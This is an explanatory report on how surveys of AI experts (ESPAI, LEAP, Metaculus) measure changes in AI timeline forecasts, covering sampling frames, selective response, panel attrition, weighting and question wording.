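A survey of published authors misses researchers who do not publish. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round warn that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. This is a gap in the *sampling frame*, the list from which a survey picks people to invite. A higher response rate would not fix it, because the missing researchers are never invited.

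If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than other authors do, leaving them out makes the combined date too late. The gap in coverage is also growing, which distorts the trend. A constant gap would make every round's date too late by a similar amount, and so would have little effect on the trend. Suppose that researchers at the leading companies expect HLMI 15 years sooner than everyone else, and that their share of the people surveyed falls from 10% to 5%. That drop would move the combined date about nine months later, so a reported fall of five years would understate the change in the wider field by about nine months.

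There is some reason to think that people at these companies expect faster progress. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. But chief executives have reasons to sound optimistic that their research staff may not share. Grace and colleagues also did not single out working in industry as a trait that affected predicted HLMI dates in 2023, although industry includes many firms far from the frontier.

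Most likely, therefore, the series slightly understates the move towards earlier dates. This would become a larger problem if the companies came to employ a large share of the field's researchers while publishing almost nothing. Organisers could measure it by drawing a separate sample of company researchers from staff lists or professional networking sites and asking them the same questions. They would have to report that group separately at first, because earlier rounds have no comparable group.

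Weighting could help correct for the low response from industry researchers who publish, but it would leave the views of unpublished researchers unknown.

### How much could selective replies explain?

At these response rates, the answers alone barely narrow down what the invited researchers believe as a group. If 10% reply and their average probability of HLMI by 2042 is 50%, the average for everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. In principle, the entire fall since 2022 could also have come from a change in who chose to answer.

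A rough model can estimate how large that change would have to be. Suppose the combined 2022 forecast gives HLMI the same chance of arriving each year until it does. With a 50% date of 2060, the chance of HLMI by 2047 is about 37%, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey. Suppose also that every researcher is certain either that HLMI will arrive by 2047 or that it won't, and that nobody changes their mind. For the first group to grow from 37% to 50% of respondents, its members would have to become about 70% more likely to reply relative to the second group. If researchers were less certain, the change would have to be even larger.

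Response rates do differ that much between groups, as the low response from industry shows. But to explain the 13-year fall, this difference would have had to appear between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 and closely follow opinions about HLMI. The release of ChatGPT in between may well have made researchers with short timelines keener to answer. It also gave all researchers a reason to revise their forecasts, which is a simpler explanation for most of the fall. The fall is good evidence that opinion among recent authors at the leading venues moved substantially towards earlier dates, though its exact size is uncertain.

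The five-year fall from 2023 to 2024 is weaker evidence. By the same calculation, it could have occurred if researchers who expected HLMI by 2042 had become only about 40% more likely to reply than the others. The response rate dropped by about a quarter between these rounds, so some change in who answered is quite plausible. Sampling error is a less likely cause. If about 60% of the 1,580 people in the 2024 analysis answered the HLMI question, as in 2023, the standard error of the change would be little more than a year. The date for the question about all occupations also moved earlier, by 18 years. This gives some support for a real change in views, but a change in who replied could have affected both questions.

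The latest date, 2042, also comes from older answers than its publication suggests. Researchers gave those answers in December 2024, so anyone who quotes 2042 in late 2026 as what AI researchers now expect is describing opinions almost two years old.

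## What do surveys that return to the same people show about AI timelines?

ESPAI draws a new sample for every round, so its forecast dates can show opinion moving in the field but not how many researchers changed their minds. Measuring that requires returning to the same people, and organisers have rarely surveyed AI experts this way. When Murphy and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys for the launch of LEAP, they found only one other group of AI experts who had been questioned repeatedly, the people who answered ESPAI in 2016.

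### The 2016 respondents, three years on

The organisers of the 2019 survey wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. After exclusions, they could match 49 people to their earlier answers, about one in seven of the original group. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares these 49 with 289 new respondents, who had all published at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conference.

| Group | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2019 |
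|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents | 2058 | – |
| The 49 who answered twice | 2062 | 2076 |
| New respondents | – | 2060 |

If the new respondents count as the later round, the date moved two years later overall. That change combines a revision of +14 years, a joiner effect of −16 and a leaver effect of +4. On this reading, people who had answered before moved their dates much later, but newcomers with earlier dates offset this, so the overall date barely changed.

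The individual answers don't support such a dramatic conclusion. As in ESPAI, each person answered in one of two question formats, and the two groups' answers moved in different directions.

| Format | People | Question | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

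For the 27 people in the first row, the median date moved from about 2063 to about 2060, and a test of their individual revisions showed no sign of a shift in either direction (p = 0.86). The 22 people in the second row became more sceptical that HLMI would arrive within 40 years (p = 0.03), even though that period now ended in 2059 instead of 2056. The move to 2076 therefore comes from fewer than half of a small group. Most of these 22 people gave HLMI much less than a 50% chance within 40 years, so their 50% dates come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the answers they gave.

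The way the organisers combined the answers adds to the doubt. Like AI Impacts, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. But instead of averaging the curves, they separately took the median across respondents of the two numbers that define each curve, its *shape* and its *scale*, and drew a single curve from those medians. This is why the 2016 date is 2058 here and 2061 in ESPAI's own series.

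Taking the median shape and median scale separately limits the influence of extreme answers, but the resulting date can be far from the median forecast. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 8 and scales of 60, 5 and 10, respectively. Their curves reach 50% after about 42, 8 and 77 years, so the median forecast is 42 years. The combined curve, with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 10, reaches 50% after only 17 years. The problem is probably much smaller with 49 people, but the combined date may still shift differently from the typical member's forecast.

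Two tests on all 49 people gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The recontacted researchers' answers are therefore weak evidence of growing scepticism between 2016 and 2019, and somewhat better evidence against the claim that people already in the field had sharply shortened their timelines by then.

Of the people who replied in 2019, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers educated in Asia had expected HLMI much sooner than others did, which fits the later 2016 forecasts of the people who replied again. However, in a regression that included several traits, none clearly predicted who would reply.

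### What the new wording prevents

The organisers kept the 2016 definition of HLMI for the people they recontacted but gave new respondents a different one. The new definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task, better than the median person paid to do each one, and it did not mention cost.

The new milestone looks easier, so people with unchanged views should have put it earlier. The new respondents instead gave 2060, two years later than the 2016 sample gave for the harder milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes this as stability, but researchers could equally have become more sceptical, with the easier definition hiding the change. Asking a random half of the new respondents about the old definition would have shown which explanation was right.

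For narrower milestones, the wording changed in the opposite direction. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible for a well-resourced lab, and the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. Since no one can achieve a task before it is feasible, a later forecast in the 2019 survey could reflect the wording alone, but an earlier one suggests a real change in views. New respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys.

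The organisers, however, also made a change that could have produced earlier dates. They asked some respondents for probabilities at set numbers of years ahead, which were 10, 20 and 50 in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. If respondents spread their probabilities over whatever years a form lists, this change would make the milestones seem closer.

The other format avoids this problem because it used the same probabilities both times. The median time until a 50% chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller fell from 30 years to 15. For matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, it fell from 35 years to 12.5, and for proving publishable theorems, from 50 to 20. These figures come from only 15 to 22 people each, but falls of this size suggest that views on some tasks had really changed. The medians for a few other tasks rose. For writing a good college history essay,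 the median rose from 7 years to 10, which the stricter wording might explain.

The recontacted researchers' answers can't confirm any of this. Only 41 gave usable forecasts for milestones, and each milestone had fewer than ten pairs of answers. In the fixed-probabilities format, their dates tended to move later (p = 0.04), but they too were answering the stricter question.

### How LEAP finds its members

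LEAP's monthly surveys avoid the long wait between rounds. Unlike ESPAI's organisers, LEAP's look for prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult.

Murphy and colleagues drew up a separate list of people to invite for each of four groups. For computer science, they chose highly cited authors and lead authors on the best-reviewed NeurIPS and ICLR papers. For economics, they used citations in research on technology and growth, and a standing panel of leading American economists. The industry list came from contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at well-funded AI companies, and the policy list from research staff at think tanks. When too few people agreed to take part, the organisers extended the lists.

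| Group | People on the extended list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| **Total** | **4,013** | **280** | **7.0%** |

The full panel had 339 experts over its first three waves. The other 59 were probably mainly people recommended by invited experts or named in *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. The organisers reassign members to groups by their current job, so a computer scientist who now works at an AI company counts as an industry employee. Grouped this way, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

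The share who joined is lower than the response rate in any ESPAI round, which is unsurprising because LEAP requires much more work. Each wave has five or six forecasting questions with long explanations, and the median expert spent 44 minutes per wave. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Because 93% of the people on the lists did not join, bounds that assume nothing about the missing answers would be as useless for LEAP as they are for ESPAI.

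About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from advanced AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the people invited.

The organisers correct for such differences by *raking*. They adjust the respondents' weights until the weighted group matches the original list on one trait, such as age, then do the same for the next trait. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so they repeat the process until all the traits match closely. The traits include experience, education, continent, ties to effective altruism and employment at a leading lab. Each of the four groups gets equal weight. After raking, lab employees made up 16% of the weighted panel, so each counted about twice as much as the average respondent.

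For the typical question, raking did not change the experts' median. The largest effect was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations, which matters if the change between two waves is also small. Raking every wave to the same original list should help comparisons over time, because the weighted mix of experts then stays constant on the recorded characteristics, even if more policy experts than economists drop out.

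It also means the LEAP median describes an unusual population, in which economists and policy experts together have half the weight. ESPAI surveys published AI researchers, so a difference between an ESPAI date and a LEAP date would not show that expert opinion had changed, even if both surveys had asked the same question.

### Who keeps answering

The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second waves, but by 4% between the second and third. Some experts evidently tried it once and decided against a monthly commitment. From the second wave to the third, the number who completed a survey fell by 1.7% among economists, 4.7% among computer scientists, 5.3% among industry employees and 7.2% among policy experts. The number of superforecasters who did so fell by 3.5%.

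These are net figures, so they understate turnover. If 20 people leave and 10 others return after missing a wave, the total falls by only 10. Anyone comparing two waves needs to know how many people answered both.

When the institute repeated a question in 2026, it reported for the first time how many people had answered both waves. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both wave 1, in summer 2025, and wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The first three waves together had 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so wave 1 had at most 399 respondents, and at least 66% of them also answered wave 8. The comparable figure for the SPF after a year is about 74%, so LEAP's retention may be similar despite its much heavier schedule.

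Murphy and colleagues report that the four groups of experts make similar forecasts, so replacing some policy experts with economists should hardly affect a median. But the groups are small enough that moderate differences could go undetected, and people can leave for reasons unrelated to their profession. For example, an expert who thinks AI is overrated may tire of monthly questions about it sooner than one who thinks it will transform the world. The organisers acknowledge that attrition could bias measured changes and plan to monitor it. They could do so by publishing, after each wave, a comparison of the earlier forecasts of people who left and people who stayed.

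### What the first repeated question found

The repeated question was how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Respondents divided 100% probability among levels of the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A person who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5.

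The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives matched figures for each group.

| People who answered both waves | Mean expected level, wave 1 | Mean expected level, wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

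These figures are means, not medians, and they average out changes in both directions. Of the participants who answered twice, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

That spread allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. If 26% of people moved by more than one level in either direction, individual changes probably had a standard deviation of about 0.9. At least 204 of the 264 people were experts, so the standard error of their average change is about 0.06. Their rise of 0.20 is about three times that, and the superforecasters' larger rise is also roughly three times its own standard error. Chance differences in who was on the panel are therefore unlikely to explain either rise.

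The share of matched experts who considered a technology of the century the most likely outcome rose from 38% in wave 1 to 53% in wave 8. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice moved from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

This is the best evidence so far that individual AI experts have revised their views in one direction, because people leaving or joining the panel can't have caused it. The passing of time doesn't explain it either, since experts who had seen no surprising progress would, if anything, have lowered their forecasts slightly with nine fewer months until 2040. But the question is about how much AI will matter, not when a milestone will arrive, so an expert could raise their forecast without changing their date for human-level AI.

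### Did membership affect the published change?

Calculating the composition effect requires the mean for all respondents in each wave. The institute's summary gives means only for people who answered both waves, but the experts' average probabilities provide a partial check.

| Average chance that AI reaches at least | All experts, wave 1 | All experts, wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 63% | 70% |
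| Level 9 | 32% | 35% |

A person's expected level equals the sum of their chances of reaching at least level 1, at least level 2 and so on. The two rises in the table therefore add 0.07 and 0.03 to the full-sample mean, a total of 0.10, compared with a matched rise of 0.20. Small increases in the chances of reaching levels 7 and 10 would account for the other 0.10. If those chances did not change, the composition effect would be about −0.10.

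The wave 8 probabilities also limit how far joiners could have raised the result. Experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Even if the remaining 30% all went to level 7, the mean would be 8.16, only 0.10 above the matched experts' mean. If the published probabilities cover everyone who answered wave 8, turnover did not create the upward shift, though it may have made the published change somewhat smaller than the matched one. The institute could replace these estimates with exact figures by publishing the two full-sample means.

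### Other reasons for members to change their answers

By wave 8, a regular member had spent several hours forecasting AI progress. Each survey gives background information and recent data, so members may have learned things that other experts with similar views had not. Part of the matched change could therefore come from taking the surveys. Members of the public also answered repeatedly and their forecasts hardly changed, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, though experts might respond differently.

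Panel members can also influence one another. The institute publishes each wave's results, so superforecasters can see what the experts said. The gap between the two groups' mean levels shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 over the nine months. Some superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, or both groups may have reacted to the same news, with superforecasters having further to move.

Some surveys encourage such influence. In the *Delphi method*, organisers show participants a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and ask them to answer again, usually to bring the group closer to agreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. These studies also return to the same people, but a matched change between their rounds partly measures how far participants moved towards the group, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a response to new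 evidence about AI.

Sarma and colleagues hope that repeated questions to the same panel will help to separate changes of mind from noise. Two answers per person can't do that, because someone who gives an expected level of 7.5 in one survey and 8.7 in another may have learned something or may just have thought about the scale differently that day. Such noise mostly cancels out in an average, but it inflates the share of people who seem to have changed their minds by more than one level. Organisers could measure this noise by asking a random part of the panel the same question again after a month in which little had happened.

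News can also arrive during a wave. On 8 May, with three days of wave 8 left, the research organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. At 80% reliability, the result for Mythos was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the figure that members had seen when the survey opened. Only members who answered after that could take it into account. If more members answer late in one wave than in another, that alone can move the median.

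*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's wave 9, presents new forecasts and does not compare them with earlier answers. The institute plans to repeat many of LEAP's questions, and revisions to some of the wave 9 forecasts would be easier to interpret because those forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress. For example, the median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

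Suppose an expert agrees with both figures and at first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. Their overall estimate is 3.6%. If they later give rapid progress a 40% chance, their overall estimate rises to 5.2%, even though they think each kind of progress is as dangerous as before. Asking the separate questions again would show which belief had changed.

### A date that depends on the panel itself

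Wave 8 also included a new question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The median expert's forecast was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Because the question was new, these forecasts do not show whether timelines became longer or shorter. Comparing them with ESPAI's dates for HLMI would mix different people, definitions and methods.

The 2050 date also depends on the assumption that most LEAP panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for this was 80%. Assuming it happens, their median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert who gave all of these median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%). Their overall chance would not reach 50% until about 2057 or 2058.

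A future comparison would need to use the same condition and the same definition of AGI. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a more demanding definition, which is performance above the top human level on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. If a later survey used the footnote's definition by mistake, the forecast date would probably be later.

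Even with identical wording, the target could move because it depends on a vote by the panel. Suppose that in some future year 45 of 100 panelists think AGI exists and 55 do not. If 12 of the doubters left and nobody replaced them, the panel would vote 45 to 43 that AGI exists, although neither the technology nor anyone's opinion had changed.

A forecaster therefore has to predict who will be on the panel as well as what AI will be able to do. At its launch, LEAP planned to run monthly surveys for three years, but the AGI question runs to the end of the century. For most of that time, "most LEAP panelists" refers to people LEAP hasn't recruited yet. If two respondents have the same view of AI, the one who expects future panelists to be easily impressed should give an earlier date than the one who expects them to be strict.

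### The dispute over a similar question

A question from LEAP's first wave had already shown how confusing this approach can be. Respondents read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The institute's report originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

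On the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger titotal pointed out that the report had confused three questions. The survey asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". The other two questions are how likely rapid progress is and how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer.

The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a good deal from the probability they give to a panel choosing "rapid". In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. They think the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it does not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

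For the question about shares, suppose the expert expects about 86% of members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these average 35%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 35% is the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely outcome. Few experts would work through this during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

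The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. It also argued that a group's judgement is more trustworthy than any single member's, and that the error had little effect on the report's main findings.

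The need for a definite result is a good reason to include such questions, but their answers don't measure what experts believe about AI. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel's vote. That would be especially useful in a survey that repeats its questions. If the 23% rises in a later wave, experts may have become more confident of rapid progress, or they may have realized that the rest of the panel is more optimistic than they thought. Some may have read the criticism and understood the question for the first time.

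Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. In it, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Experts who expected less had no scenario to choose, and the description may have led others to treat such progress as the minimum. If this effect stayed the same size, it would shift the answers in every wave but largely cancel out when waves are compared. But the effect may change as 2030 approaches and experts get a better idea of whether such robots are coming.

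### Forecasting sites that anyone can join

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also collects repeated forecasts from many of the same people, but anyone can register, choose which questions to answer and revise a forecast at any time. In the same discussion, Bouchard argued that its users tend to be optimistic about AI capabilities because the site is popular in online communities where many people expect AGI soon. At the time, the Metaculus median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032.

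New users can move Metaculus's combined date, just as new members can move a panel's median. Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts. This helps the combined date reflect new information, but also means the date can move even when nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind.

In a simplified example, five users forecast 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2045, and the two most recent forecasts count double. If the users who answered 2040 and 2045 updated last, the total weight is 7 and the running total passes half of it at 2040, which is the weighted median. If the users who answered 2028 and 2030 then re-enter the same forecasts, theirs count double instead, and the weighted median drops ten years to 2030 even though nobody has changed their forecast.

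A matched comparison is possible on such a site because each forecast belongs to an account. The analyst would have to include only people who entered or confirmed a forecast in both periods. An old forecast that remains on the site may belong to someone who still agrees with it or to someone who stopped visiting years ago. Counting abandoned forecasts as unchanged opinions would make the measured revision too small.
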